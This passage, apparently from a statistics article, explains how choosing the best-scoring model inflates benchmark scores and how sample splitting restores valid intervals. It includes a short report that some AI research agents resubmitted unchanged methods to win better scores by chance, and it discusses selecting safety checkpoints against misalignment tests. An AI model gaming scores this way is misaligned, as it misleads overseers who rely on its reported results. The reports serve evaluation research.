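Neufeld and colleagues want conditional coverage. They consider a government that tests several social programmes in a randomized trial, adopts the one with the best result, and needs to know that programme's effect. Bonferroni intervals are least reliable when the government has adopted an inferior programme, so it is "wrong twice", once about which programme is best and once about how well the adopted one works.

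Leeb and Pötscher (2006) make the argument more abstractly in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* Once the analyst has seen which model the data selected, samples that would have led to a different selection are arguably no longer relevant to the precision of the estimate. Conditional coverage also makes hypothesis tests simple. A developer with such an interval can test whether the released model passes more than 70 percent of items, and the test has a known error rate given that this model was selected. It is unclear how to get such a test from a guarantee that averages over different models.

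The objection to conditional coverage is that it can make intervals too wide to be useful. If an analyst uses all the data both to choose a winner and to build a conditional interval for it, the width depends on how clearly the winner won. The interval resembles the naive one after a clear win but can be enormous after a near tie, because choosing the winner has then used most of the information in its score. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that the average width of such intervals is infinite. They concede that conditional coverage can "virtually eliminate all power", and that unconditional coverage may then be the more realistic aim.

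Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, point out that the conditional methods they discuss are valid only for specific, formal selection rules, and that analysts rarely stick to one formal rule if they dislike its result. They therefore want intervals that remain valid however the selection happened, including through unreported informal decisions. They prove that this requirement is equivalent to simultaneous coverage, in which the intervals for all candidates hold at once. If every interval holds, so does the one for the chosen candidate. Conversely, the worst possible rule picks a candidate whose interval misses whenever such a candidate exists, so coverage under that rule is exactly the probability that no interval misses.

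Much of the dispute is about what to do when the same data must be used both to choose a model and to measure its performance. A reporting split gives conditional coverage even after informal selection, and the width of its interval depends on the number of reporting items, not on how close the models' scores were. A developer who can set items aside therefore has much less reason to settle for average validity.

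### One release a year, or hundreds of entries

Suppose a developer that releases one model a year could repeat this year's choice 100 times, with candidates like those in the second simulation. It would release the best candidate about 91 times, and a Bonferroni interval would contain the model's true score in all of those. It would release another candidate about 9 times, and the interval would miss the true score once or twice. An interval with exactly 90 percent conditional coverage would miss about 10 times in all, roughly 9 times when the best candidate was released and once when another was.

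The conditional interval makes more errors in total but spreads them evenly, while Bonferroni makes fewer, all of which fall on customers who have already received an inferior model. Which is preferable depends on how much harm an error does in each case. If the main danger is that customers rely too heavily on a weak model, the conditional guarantee directly addresses it. The developer's customers also use one known model, so good coverage for the models it might have released instead doesn't help them. Since the developer controls its own data, it can reserve a split for reporting and avoid extremely wide intervals.

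The operator of a public leaderboard can't write down every rule that readers will use to select a model. One reader looks at the top entry, another at the best cheap model, and a third at the best model from a particular company. Even if nobody selected anything, about 15 of 300 ordinary 95 percent intervals would miss the true score, so the case for simultaneous coverage is strong. For 300 entries, Bonferroni intervals at the 95 percent level are about 1.9 times as wide as ordinary ones. On a 1,000-item benchmark, a model with a 70 percent pass rate would get a margin of about 5.5 points instead of 2.8. That margin is large but usable, whereas a conditional interval computed from all the data could be useless whenever the top two entries were nearly tied.

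Average validity is more concrete for a leaderboard that announces a new leader every month for years. With unconditional coverage of 95 percent, the intervals for at least about 19 in 20 of those announcements should contain the leader's true performance. A developer with one release a year would need 20 years to make 20 announcements. The leaderboard's long-run record is less reassuring to a company that buys this month's leader, because the misses may be concentrated in the months when a lucky entry came first.

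An operator who wants conditional coverage for the leader can rank the entries on one set of items and report the leader's score on another. Ranking the entries again on the second set and publishing the top score would reintroduce selection bias. An outsider who sees only one total score per entry cannot use this method, because there is nothing to split. Neufeld and colleagues make the same point about their winner example, where each candidate has a single measurement.

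### Why the same data cannot supply the correction

An alternative is to use all the data both to select the model and to estimate its score. The analyst would estimate the distribution of the winner's score after selection, perhaps by resampling, and adjust the interval to match. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, proved that no method can estimate that distribution reliably for every possible set of true parameter values, even with very large samples.

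In linear regression, an analyst may use the data to decide which variables to keep, then estimate the coefficients from the same data. The distribution of the resulting estimates depends on the unknown true coefficients in a complicated way and can have two peaks. For any fixed set of true coefficients, there are estimators of this distribution whose error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so estimating it seems feasible at first.

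The sample size an estimator needs depends on the true coefficients, and no sample size is enough for all their possible values. For the estimators that work at each fixed value, the worst-case probability of an error above some fixed size tends to 1 as the sample grows. The textbook interval near 100 percent fails for the same reason, which is that a guarantee at each value need not hold uniformly over all values.

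Correcting a reported score for selection is difficult because the right correction depends on the true gap between the candidates, which the data may not measure precisely enough. Suppose a developer scores two candidates, each on its own 1,000 items, and reports the higher score. Candidate A has a true pass rate of 70 percent. If B's is also 70 percent, the winner's score exceeds its own true rate by an average of 0.8 points, using a normal approximation. If B's is 68 percent, the average excess is 0.5 points, and if it is 66 percent, the excess is only 0.1 points. The measured gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so the data can't reliably distinguish a tie from a gap of 2 points.

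Adding items doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the correction relative to the width of the interval. With 100,000 items per candidate, the developer can easily recognize a gap of 2 points, but a gap of 0.2 points is as hard to tell from a tie as a gap of 2 was before. The possible corrections and the standard error have both shrunk to a tenth of their former size.

The result covers many selection methods, including the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances a model's fit against its number of variables. It also applies to estimates of the bias that selection causes and to resampling methods such as the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. Leeb and Pötscher prove a similar result for the distribution given the selected model, so choosing between conditional and unconditional coverage does not avoid the problem. The main exceptions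 occur when the estimate of interest is uncorrelated, in large samples, with the quantities that drive the selection.

The theorem rules out a method that learns the exact effect of selection from the data and corrects for it equally well whatever the true parameter values are. Leeb and Pötscher note that valid intervals after selection are still possible. Bonferroni intervals, for example, allow for the worst case and so don't need an estimate of the distribution.

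A separate sample makes that estimate unnecessary. Once the developer has chosen a candidate on the selection split, the number of passes on n independent items in the reporting split follows a binomial distribution whose only unknown is the winner's pass rate, G(â). The gap between A and B affected which candidate won, but it has no further effect on the winner's new score.

*Post-Model-Selection Inference* (2019), an entry in a statistician's online notebook, says that sample splitting addresses the root of the problem and asks why it isn't everyone's default. It adds that the method is easy for independent data, where a random split is enough, but that the theoretical difficulties return with dependent data.

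## How picking the best scorer inflates its score

If a team scores 20 equally good candidates and reports the highest score, that score will usually be too high. In the earlier example, every candidate had a true pass rate of 70 percent, and each score had a standard error of 1.45 points on 1,000 items. How far the reported score exceeds the true rate, and how often the naive interval around it contains that rate, depend on how large the highest of the 20 random errors tends to be.

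### Twenty equally good candidates

Suppose that the candidates' errors are independent, as they would be if each candidate faced its own 1,000 items. Candidate k's score is then

score of k = p + SE × Z_k

Here p is the true pass rate that all the candidates share, and Z_k is the candidate's error in units of the standard error, which approximately follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score goes to the candidate with the largest Z:

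highest score = p + SE × (largest of Z₁, …, Z_K)

Each Z averages 0, but the largest of several averages more than 0. Call this average κ_K. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give values of 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. For 20 candidates it is 1.87, so the expected excess is

SE × κ_K = 1.45 × 1.87 = 2.7 points

The winner therefore shows about 72.7 percent on average. On fresh items its expected score would fall back to 70.

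The naive interval is too high to contain 70 when the winner's error exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Any one candidate has a 97.5 percent chance of staying below that limit, and all 20 stay below it with probability 0.975²⁰, or about 60 percent. (The winner's score is almost never too low, since that would require all 20 candidates to be very unlucky.) An interval labelled 95 percent thus has coverage of about 60 percent. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

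| Equally good candidates | Winner's average excess | Coverage of the naive 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 95% |
| 2 | 0.8 points | 95% |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 88% |
| 20 | 2.7 points | 60% |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 8% |

With two candidates, the winner's score is already too high on average. Coverage is still 95 percent because intervals entirely above the true rate become almost twice as common while intervals entirely below it nearly disappear. A developer who uses the interval to claim that a model passes "at least" some share of items could not detect this problem from coverage alone.

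Using four times as many items would reduce the excess to 1.35 points, but it would also halve the width of the interval, so coverage would stay at 60 percent for exactly tied candidates.

A developer can suffer from the winner's curse with only one new candidate. Suppose the developer keeps a new version only if it scores higher than the current one. If the new version is truly worse by one standard error of the measured difference, it will usually score lower. Hu and Tang calculate that when it does score higher, the measured gain exceeds the true gain by an average of 1.53 standard errors.

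Hu and Tang tested this kind of arithmetic on AI systems that improve their own instructions. A language model wrote four new versions of its instruction, scored them on a small set of items and kept the best if it beat the original. They also scored the versions on 600 separate items. Across 72 changes that the systems accepted in the first round, the measured gain exceeded the gain on the separate items by an average of 9.1 points when the selection set had 16 items. The theory, with inputs from a pilot study, predicted 9.0. The average excess was 3.2 points with 64 items, against a predicted 3.8, and 0.1 with 256 items, against a predicted 1.3. For particular tasks, the predictions were off by several points. Later rounds, in which the system reuses the same items, need a different analysis.

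### Similar candidates and clear leaders

Candidates usually face the same items, so they share some of their luck. If a benchmark happens to contain many questions that suit a particular base model, all its fine-tuned versions will benefit. Shared luck raises or lowers all their scores together and has no effect on which one wins. The winner's curse comes only from the luck that differs between candidates. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected excess for equally good candidates is

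SE × √(1 − ρ) × κ_K

For the 20 candidates this gives:

| Correlation between scores | Winner's average excess | Coverage of the naive 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 points | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 points | 79% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 92% |

A developer estimating the winner's curse can easily use the wrong correlation. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) trained five versions of a small Qwen model and compared their answers on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across all the items together, the versions' results had a correlation of 0.90. But the leaderboard in the study averages benchmark accuracies with equal weight. GSM8K has only 1,319 items against MMLU's 14,042, so its accuracy is much noisier, and it contributed 91 percent of the variance in the average. The versions were less alike on GSM8K, so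 their average scores had a correlation of only 0.46. A developer who used 0.90 would underestimate the winner's curse by more than half. The correlation also depends on which population the benchmark represents. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen instead treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the random draws.

Real differences in ability reduce the excess too, as the earlier example with two candidates showed. The formula behind that example is

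expected excess = σ × φ(gap / σ)

Here the gap is the difference between the two models' true pass rates, and σ is the standard error of the difference between their scores. φ is the height of the standard bell curve, which is 0.40 at zero and falls quickly on either side. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) work through an example with 500 items and independent results. When the true rates are 50 and 50.5 percent, the worse model wins 43 percent of the time and the winner's score is too high by 1.25 points on average. The average excess falls to 0.008 points when the true rates are 50 and 60 percent.

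Most groups of candidates fall between a tie and a clear lead. Suppose the true rates of the 20 candidates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, twice the standard error of each score. The winner's score will then exceed the group's average true rate by about 6 points. By Hu and Tang's formula, 4.8 of those points are real and 1.2 are luck. The winner is much better than the average candidate, though its score exaggerates how good it is. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 selection items, the share of the winner's lead that was real ranged from 1 to 51 percent.

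### Correcting the top of a leaderboard

Xu and colleagues developed RULER, a method for estimating how much luck contributes to each position on a public leaderboard. It requires every model's result on every item. RULER repeatedly draws a smaller random sample of items, with replacement, and re-ranks the models on each sample. It then compares the winner's score on the sample with the same model's score on the full benchmark. The average difference shows how much a model gains from being chosen for its score on a random set of items. RULER rescales this difference to account for the smaller samples, then subtracts it from the published top score. Each draw keeps all the models' results on an item together, which preserves the correlations between models.

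Each sample contains N^0.9 items, or 268 for a benchmark of 500. The ordinary bootstrap draws as many items as the benchmark has and treats the observed gaps between models as real. When models are truly tied, those gaps are noise, and they make the leader's position look more secure than it is. A smaller sample adds enough new noise to outweigh these accidental gaps, but it can also outweigh real ones. In the example with true rates of 50 and 60 percent, the method subtracts an average of 0.18 points although there is almost no bias to remove.

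On 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven exceeded 1 point. The smallest was for WildBench, which has 988 items, and the largest was for LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has 50. The size of the top model's lead also affected the correction. On the 114-item telecom part of Tau2-Bench, a customer service test, one model was so far ahead that its score of 98.2 percent fell by only 0.2 points.

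Xu and colleagues' main example is the February 2026 leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Two of its 173 entries tied for the lead with 79.2 percent. RULER lowered both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3 percent. If all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent, the expected inflation would have been about 4.9 points. Similar errors and real differences between models removed most of this inflation. The 0.9 points that remained were still larger than seven of the 13 increases in the leaderboard's top score during 2025.

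The researchers checked the method by sample splitting. They randomly split each benchmark's items in half, ranked the models on one half, and rescored the chosen models on the other, repeating this 200 times per benchmark. After averaging out the noise of individual splits, the first-placed model's score on the selection half differed from its score on the other half by 2.38 points on average across benchmarks. RULER's correction, calculated from the selection half alone, reduced this difference to 0.73 points. Both figures are for half-size benchmarks, where the winner's curse is about 1.4 times as large as on the full set. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the correction cut the winner's average bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but its typical error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because most of the remaining error was ordinary noise, which a bias correction can't remove.

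Xu and colleagues prove that RULER removes the main part of the bias on large benchmarks, provided that models fall into tiers, with exact ties within each tier and fixed gaps between tiers. This assumption excludes gaps about as large as the sampling noise, where Leeb and Pötscher's impossibility result applies. They acknowledge that RULER can leave some bias or overcorrect when such gaps occur. RULER also provides intervals for the models' ranks, but not for their corrected scores.

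### Selection that readers cannot see

RULER can account for the models on the leaderboard but not for those that developers tested and withdrew. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where visitors see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. The organizers let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. They found 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

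Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model, submitted under different names to measure the effect of luck alone, received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Their intervals overlapped, as they should for identical models, but a company allowed to publish only the higher rating would have gained four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

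The second comparison and the paper's simulations of a company that picks the best of many versions both mix luck with real differences in quality. The highest rating in a varied group exceeds the average partly because some versions are better, so only part of the excess is inflation. The size of the simulated gain is also uncertain, because Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Their stronger evidence against private testing is the identical copies and the unequal access. They recommend a public limit on private tests and permanent publication of every score.

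A reader who sees only the published score can't correct it in the usual way, because both the number of hidden versions and their correlation are unknown. Yang and Chen therefore turn the problem around and ask how many hidden tries a published lead could survive. They assume the worst case for a company that claims to beat a competitor, which is that every one of its k versions is exactly as good as the competitor's model. The probability that the best version leads by more than the published margin m through luck is then

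average over G of [ 1 − Φ( (m − G) / √(1 − ρ) )^k ]

The margin is in units of one model's standard error. G is the luck common to all the margins, including the competitor's luck, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden versions' scores. For a given G, the Φ term is the chance that one version stays below the margin. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k versions do, so the bracket is the chance that at least one exceeds the margin.

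For each possible ρ, Yang and Chen find the largest k that keeps this probability at or below 5 percent. Plotting k against ρ gives their sensitivity curve. If k is 17 at a correlation of 0.56, the lead is still statistically significant with up to 17 hidden versions, provided every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve doesn't estimate how many versions the company tried. At correlations near 1, the number of versions hardly matters because they all get almost the same score. In the scenarios Yang and Chen examined, 27 correlated versions had the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones.

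They applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked freely downloadable models on six benchmarks. In 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically significant even if nobody had tested any hidden versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, while a one-sided test requires 1.64. These models may still differ, but the leaderboard had too few items to show it. Hidden selection could therefore change the conclusion for only three pairs.

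The top-ranked model was one of the three, with a lead of 2.61 standard errors. This lead is significant if the company had only one version to submit. At the correlations that Yang and Chen took from public model families, it remains significant with up to 13 to 17 hidden versions. For it to remain significant with 27, the number Meta tested on the Arena, every pair of hidden versions would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the method's other inputs. Outsiders cannot check whether the versions were that similar. The curve also assumes that the company fixed its list of versions before seeing any benchmark results, so it does not apply if early scores guided the design of later versions.

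### When tuning on the test set changes little

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) provides evidence that selection on test data is often less harmful than textbooks suggest. The researchers trained 36,000 models on two image or signal classification tasks and three language tasks. In each run, they split the data afresh and trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. They then picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compared the test scores of these two picks.

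Choosing on the test set raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model type and task in the main results, the gain was smaller than the score's standard deviation across runs. On CIFAR-10, the two selection rules chose the same model in almost half the runs. Some settings were better than others, so one candidate often had a clear lead and luck had little influence.

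Rankings barely changed either. Fregonara and colleagues ranked eight types of model on each task, once after tuning them on validation data and once after tuning them on test data. The two rankings were identical on three tasks. On the other two, one pair of neighbours with nearly equal scores swapped places, but the best model stayed the same. The researchers conclude that developers who tune on test data should feel able to say so.

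This reassures readers who only want to know which model is better. If tuning adds about a point to every model's score, the additions cancel out in a comparison, but when a developer reports an interval for one model, the whole interval moves up. If nothing else about the scores changed, a shift of half a standard error would reduce the coverage of a 95 percent interval to about 92 percent, and a shift of one standard error would reduce it to about 83 percent. In the experiment, test-set tuning produced a statistically significant gain in all 40 combinations of model type and task. The average gain was about half the run-to-run standard deviation on the image and signal tasks and 0.7 to 1.0 times it on the language tasks. Even a gain smaller than the noise can bring an interval's coverage below 95 percent.

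The rankings also depend on everyone tuning in the same way. On MRPC, DeBERTa-v3-small scored 86.2 percent and RoBERTa-base 86.0 when the researchers tuned both on validation data. Tuning on test data raised RoBERTa's score to 87.1. If only RoBERTa's developer had done this, the weaker model would have appeared to lead by almost a point. The Arena's private testing created this kind of inequality. The experiment covered only 30 random settings per run, with one larger check of 100. Fregonara and colleagues caution that tuning methods that learn from earlier scores could inflate results more.

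### Choosing the model with the fewest failures

In a safety test, a developer usually picks the candidate with the fewest failures, so the winner's curse makes its failure rate look too low. Suppose 20 checkpoints each comply with 2 percent of harmful requests, and a developer tests each on a separate set of 500 requests. Each checkpoint fails 10 times on average, but the best of the 20 averages only 4.7 failures, or 0.9 percent. If the developer reports a one-sided 95 percent Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure rate, that limit falls below the true 2 percent about 3 percent of the time for a checkpoint chosen in advance, but about 43 percent of the time for the best of the 20.

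Rare failures are even easier to miss. If every checkpoint had a true failure rate of 0.2 percent, at least one of the 20 would almost certainly pass all 500 requests. A developer who released that checkpoint could truthfully report no failures in testing, even though that checkpoint was no safer than the other 19.

One remedy is to use a stricter limit for every candidate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this to prompts for AI models that screen inputs for attacks. It calculates an exact upper bound on each prompt's rate of missed attacks, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of prompts. In the example with 20 checkpoints, the correction would raise the upper limit for a checkpoint with 5 failures from 2.1 to 3.0 percent.

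The problem grows when AI systems generate the candidates. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and compliance with harmful requests, in small language models. The agents' best methods scored higher than ideas from experienced human researchers, but Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' figure is the best score among roughly 150 methods, so it is too high on average. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score from noise, which the researchers treated as cheating. For their final check, the researchers used one held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit not used in the choice. The chosen methods still beat the untrained models on almost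 every kind of behaviour.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticized Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 on similar grounds, arguing that the released snapshot could be a "lucky roll" that passed the company's particular tests but shared other snapshots' tendency to fail similar ones. Some of the card's co-authors disputed this account. One replied that the team had not worked very hard at making the model pass its alignment assessment. Another said the team gave less weight to tests that had informed training, but acknowledged that it had not deliberately held back any test until the end.

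Passing even an imperfect test tells us something about a model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* considers a pessimistic case in which only 1 percent of candidate models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A model that passes then has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. If aligned models were 50 times as likely to pass, the chance would be about one in three. These figures do not depend on how many models failed before one passed, provided the share of aligned candidates is known. In practice a developer does not know that share, and a long run of failures would suggest it is low.

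## Why one untouched split gives a valid interval, and what it costs

A team can get an honest confidence interval without working out how selection distorted its scores. Before anyone sees a score, the team randomly divides the benchmark items into a selection split and a reporting split. It uses the selection split however it likes to choose one candidate. Then it runs that candidate on the reporting split and publishes the resulting score with an ordinary confidence interval.

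In 1974 the statistician G. A. Barnard wrote that sample splitting might be "one of the most seriously neglected ideas in statistics". David Cox analysed it mathematically a year later. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) restates Cox's set-up, in which an analyst has measurements from several populations, at most one of which has a mean above zero. The analyst divides each population's measurements into two portions, picks the population with the highest average in the first portion, and tests only that population, using only its second portion. Similarly, a team can choose among candidate models using one set of items and report the chosen model's score on another.

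### The proof

Let S be the selection split and T the reporting split, including each candidate's answers on it. Let C(a, T) be the interval the team would compute for candidate a from T. The team applies its rule to S to choose a candidate, â.

1. Fix the selection split at some particular value, S = s. The rule now returns one particular candidate, a, so nothing about the choice is random any more.
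2. T is independent of S. Knowing that S = s therefore tells us nothing about which items landed in T or how candidate a will do on them.
3. For a candidate named in advance, the ordinary interval contains the true pass rate with probability at least 1 − α. By steps 1 and 2, candidate a is in the same position as one named in advance, so

Pr( G(â) ∈ C(â, T) | S = s ) = Pr( G(a) ∈ C(a, T) ) ≥ 1 − α

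4. This holds for every s. Averaging over all the values of s that lead to the same candidate gives conditional coverage for that candidate, and unconditional coverage follows.

The rule may also use coin flips, hunches or results from other benchmarks. As long as these are independent of T, we can fix them along with S and the proof still works.

Step 2 fails when a team selects and reports on the same items, because for the winner they are no longer a typical draw.

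The proof doesn't depend on the number of candidates or the selection rule, so it holds whether the team tried 20 prompts or 20,000. The team may also have written new prompts after reading the failures, trained on the selection items, or dropped a candidate because an engineer disliked its tone, and nobody needs a record of any of this. Neufeld and colleagues count this as a main advantage of splitting over conditional methods that use all the data.

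A team needs the untouched split even if it never trains a model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes this point about researchers who compare prompts for labelling text.

### What the proof assumes

The reporting items must be independent draws from the population that the interval is about. When they are not, coverage can fall far below the nominal level, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows. Qiu assembled tests of 100 school mathematics problems, either from 100 different templates or from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95 percent interval was about equally wide in both cases, but its coverage was 99 percent with 100 templates and 51 percent with 10.

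The proof applies to generalized accuracy, which is a candidate's accuracy on the population the items were drawn from. If the target is instead accuracy on this exact list of 1,000 items, the two halves are not independent, because the items in one half determine which items are in the other. If the selection half happened to suit the winner, the reporting half would suit it less than the full list does, and its reported score would tend to be too low.

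The interval is valid only if nobody has used the reporting items to train, design or choose the candidate. Splitting a benchmark at random doesn't undo earlier exposure, because a model pretrained on the whole benchmark has been trained on both halves.

The team may use the reporting split only once. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course note, warns that researchers commonly run several experiments and then apply a standard significance test to the best result. It calls this invalid and adds that the problem does not arise if they use the test set only once. The team must also be willing to publish whatever score it gets. Suppose a candidate's true pass rate is 70 percent, and the team publishes its score on 500 reporting items only if that score is at least 70 percent. The published scores would then average about 71.6 percent, even though the team tested only one candidate.

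Finally, the interval formula must have close to its stated coverage at the size of the reporting split. Step 3 relies on the formula's coverage for a candidate named in advance, so any shortfall there carries over to the reported interval.

### The 20 candidates again

For the 20 candidates with a true pass rate of 70 percent, the highest score on all 1,000 items was 2.7 points too high on average, and the naive interval around it contained the true rate only about 60 percent of the time.

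Suppose the team puts 500 items in each split. The winner's score on the selection split is even more inflated, by about 3.8 points, because scores on fewer items vary more by chance. This doesn't affect the reported result, because the team doesn't report that score. On the reporting split, the winner's expected score is 70 percent, and its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 points. The 95 percent interval is plus or minus 4.0 points instead of 2.8, and its coverage is back to about 95 percent.

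In general, keeping a share f of the items for reporting multiplies the margin by 1/√f, which is about 1.4 for half of the items and 2.2 for a fifth.

### How to divide the items

Having fewer items for selection also makes the team's choice less reliable. This didn't matter for the 20 candidates because they were equally good, but candidates usually differ in quality.

Suppose candidate A's true pass rate is 2 points higher than B's, and the two get different results on 10 percent of items. A alone passes 6 percent of items and B alone passes 4 percent. Give each item a value of +1 if only A passes it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. These values have a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.10 − 0.02², or 0.0996, so the measured gap between the candidates has a standard error of

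√( 0.0996 / n )

The standard error is 1.41 points with 500 items and 1.00 with 1,000. The true gap of 2 points is therefore 1.42 standard errors with 500 items and 2.00 with 1,000. By the normal approximation, A scores higher about 92 percent of the time with 500 items and 98 percent of the time with 1,000.

Choosing on half of the items thus raises the chance of releasing the worse candidate from about 2 to 8 percent. Since B is only 2 points worse, the average loss in true performance is small. It rises from 0.05 to 0.16 points. Other ways of dividing 1,000 items give:

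| Selection items | Reporting items | Better candidate wins | Average loss from wrong choices | Margin at a 70 percent pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 81% | 0.37 points | ± 3.2 points |
| 500 | 500 | 92% | 0.16 points | ± 4.0 points |
| 700 | 300 | 95% | 0.09 points | ± 5.2 points |
| 800 | 200 | 96% | 0.07 points | ± 6.4 points |

Choosing between these two candidates takes relatively few items because they agree on 90 percent of them, and the items they agree on don't affect the gap between their scores. But every item contributes noise to the reported score, so a team with two or three similar finalists has good reason to keep at least half of its items for reporting.

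The balance shifts when the candidates are many and differ more. In the earlier example of 20 candidates with differing true rates, the winner on 1,000 items had a true rate 4.8 points above the group's average. Choosing on 500 items would reduce that advantage to 4.4 points, so the team would release a model 0.4 points worse on average.

Cox's calculations show the same pattern. Cox measured the chance that an analyst picks the right population and then finds its mean significantly above zero. The figures below are for a test at the 1 percent level, when the right population's true mean is four standard errors above zero:

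| Populations | 20% used for selection | 40% used for selection | 60% used for selection | All data, corrected for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| 10 | 54% | 64% | 53% | 82% |

The best of the three divisions uses a fifth of the data for selection when there are two populations and two fifths when there are ten. The last column is for a test that uses all the data for both selection and testing and corrects for the number of populations, so the analyst must know that number. Splitting achieves most of that test's success rate without requiring it. Vovk reports that Cox put the method's overall efficiency at about 80 percent.

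The International Network's suggested division, which reserves 20 to 30 percent of items for the final result, would leave a margin of 5.2 to 6.4 points on a 1,000-item benchmark. That can make sense when a team expects to try many prompts and settings, but it loses a lot of precision if the team only has to choose between two finished models. In *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*, Dobbin and Simon developed an algorithm that looks for the best proportion instead of using a fixed rule. They studied classifiers trained on part of the data, so a larger training share also changes the model itself.

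### What splitting guarantees without a correct model

Rinaldo, Wasserman and G'Sell (2019) work out what splitting achieves when the analyst doesn't trust any statistical model of the data. Their paper, *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting for High-Dimensional, Assumption-Lean Inference*, is the published version of the 2016 paper discussed earlier. The analyst wants to predict an outcome from many variables, and uses half of the data to pick variables and fit a formula, and the other half to estimate how far the formula's predictions miss on average. The researchers don't assume that the true relationship has the formula's shape, or that the analyst picked good variables.

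They show that the interval for this average error has coverage of at least

1 − α − C / √n

Here n is the size of the reporting half, and the constant C is the same for every selection rule and data distribution the result covers. The interval's width also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The equivalent result for a benchmark does not need any of the assumptions about item difficulty that NIST's mixed models rely on.

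To make the guarantee hold for all the distributions at once, Rinaldo and colleagues slightly change the quantity they estimate. They cap extreme predictions and add a little artificial noise so that the variance can't shrink to zero. Without a step like this, the normal approximation can fail however the analyst splits the data, as it does on benchmarks for models that pass nearly every item.

They also compare splitting with the "uniform" approach described earlier, which uses all the data. In their test problem, an analyst picks the largest of D unknown averages. The width of the splitting interval doesn't depend on D, while the width of the uniform interval grows with √(log D). The team with 20 candidates can check this with Bonferroni intervals, a simple uniform method. On all 1,000 items, Bonferroni gives a margin of 4.4 points, compared with 4.0 from the split. With eight candidates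 or fewer, Bonferroni would be narrower. (Methods that make use of the similarity between candidates can do better than Bonferroni.)

What splitting loses is the quality of the choice. Rinaldo and colleagues separate the two effects with an identity, which for a benchmark reads:

reported score − best candidate's true rate = (reported score − chosen candidate's true rate) + (chosen candidate's true rate − best candidate's true rate)

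Splitting keeps the first bracket small, on the order of 1/√n, however many candidates there are. The second bracket is the loss from choosing the wrong candidate, which can grow because the analyst has less data to choose with. The researchers prove that when there are many candidates, no method can keep the total small in every case, so splitting must sometimes lead to a clearly worse choice. They call this the "inference-prediction tradeoff". They use equal halves for simplicity and do not determine the best proportion.

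Splitting also wastes some information. The selection split usually contains more information about the winner than the fact that it won, and the reported interval doesn't use the rest. Rasines and Young (2021), in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, cite a proof that methods which recover this information always do better in principle, but add that they can be very complicated to implement.

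### Small reporting splits

Halving a small benchmark widens the interval and can also make the textbook formula fail. For the earlier model with a true pass rate of 98 percent, going from 100 items to 50 reduces coverage from about 87 percent to 64 percent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied this problem by simulation. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell-curve approximation.) They drew true pass rates evenly from 0 to 1, simulated 200 sets of results for each, and counted how often various intervals contained the true rate. With 100 items, the textbook 95 percent interval contained it 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer items it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95 percent of the time.

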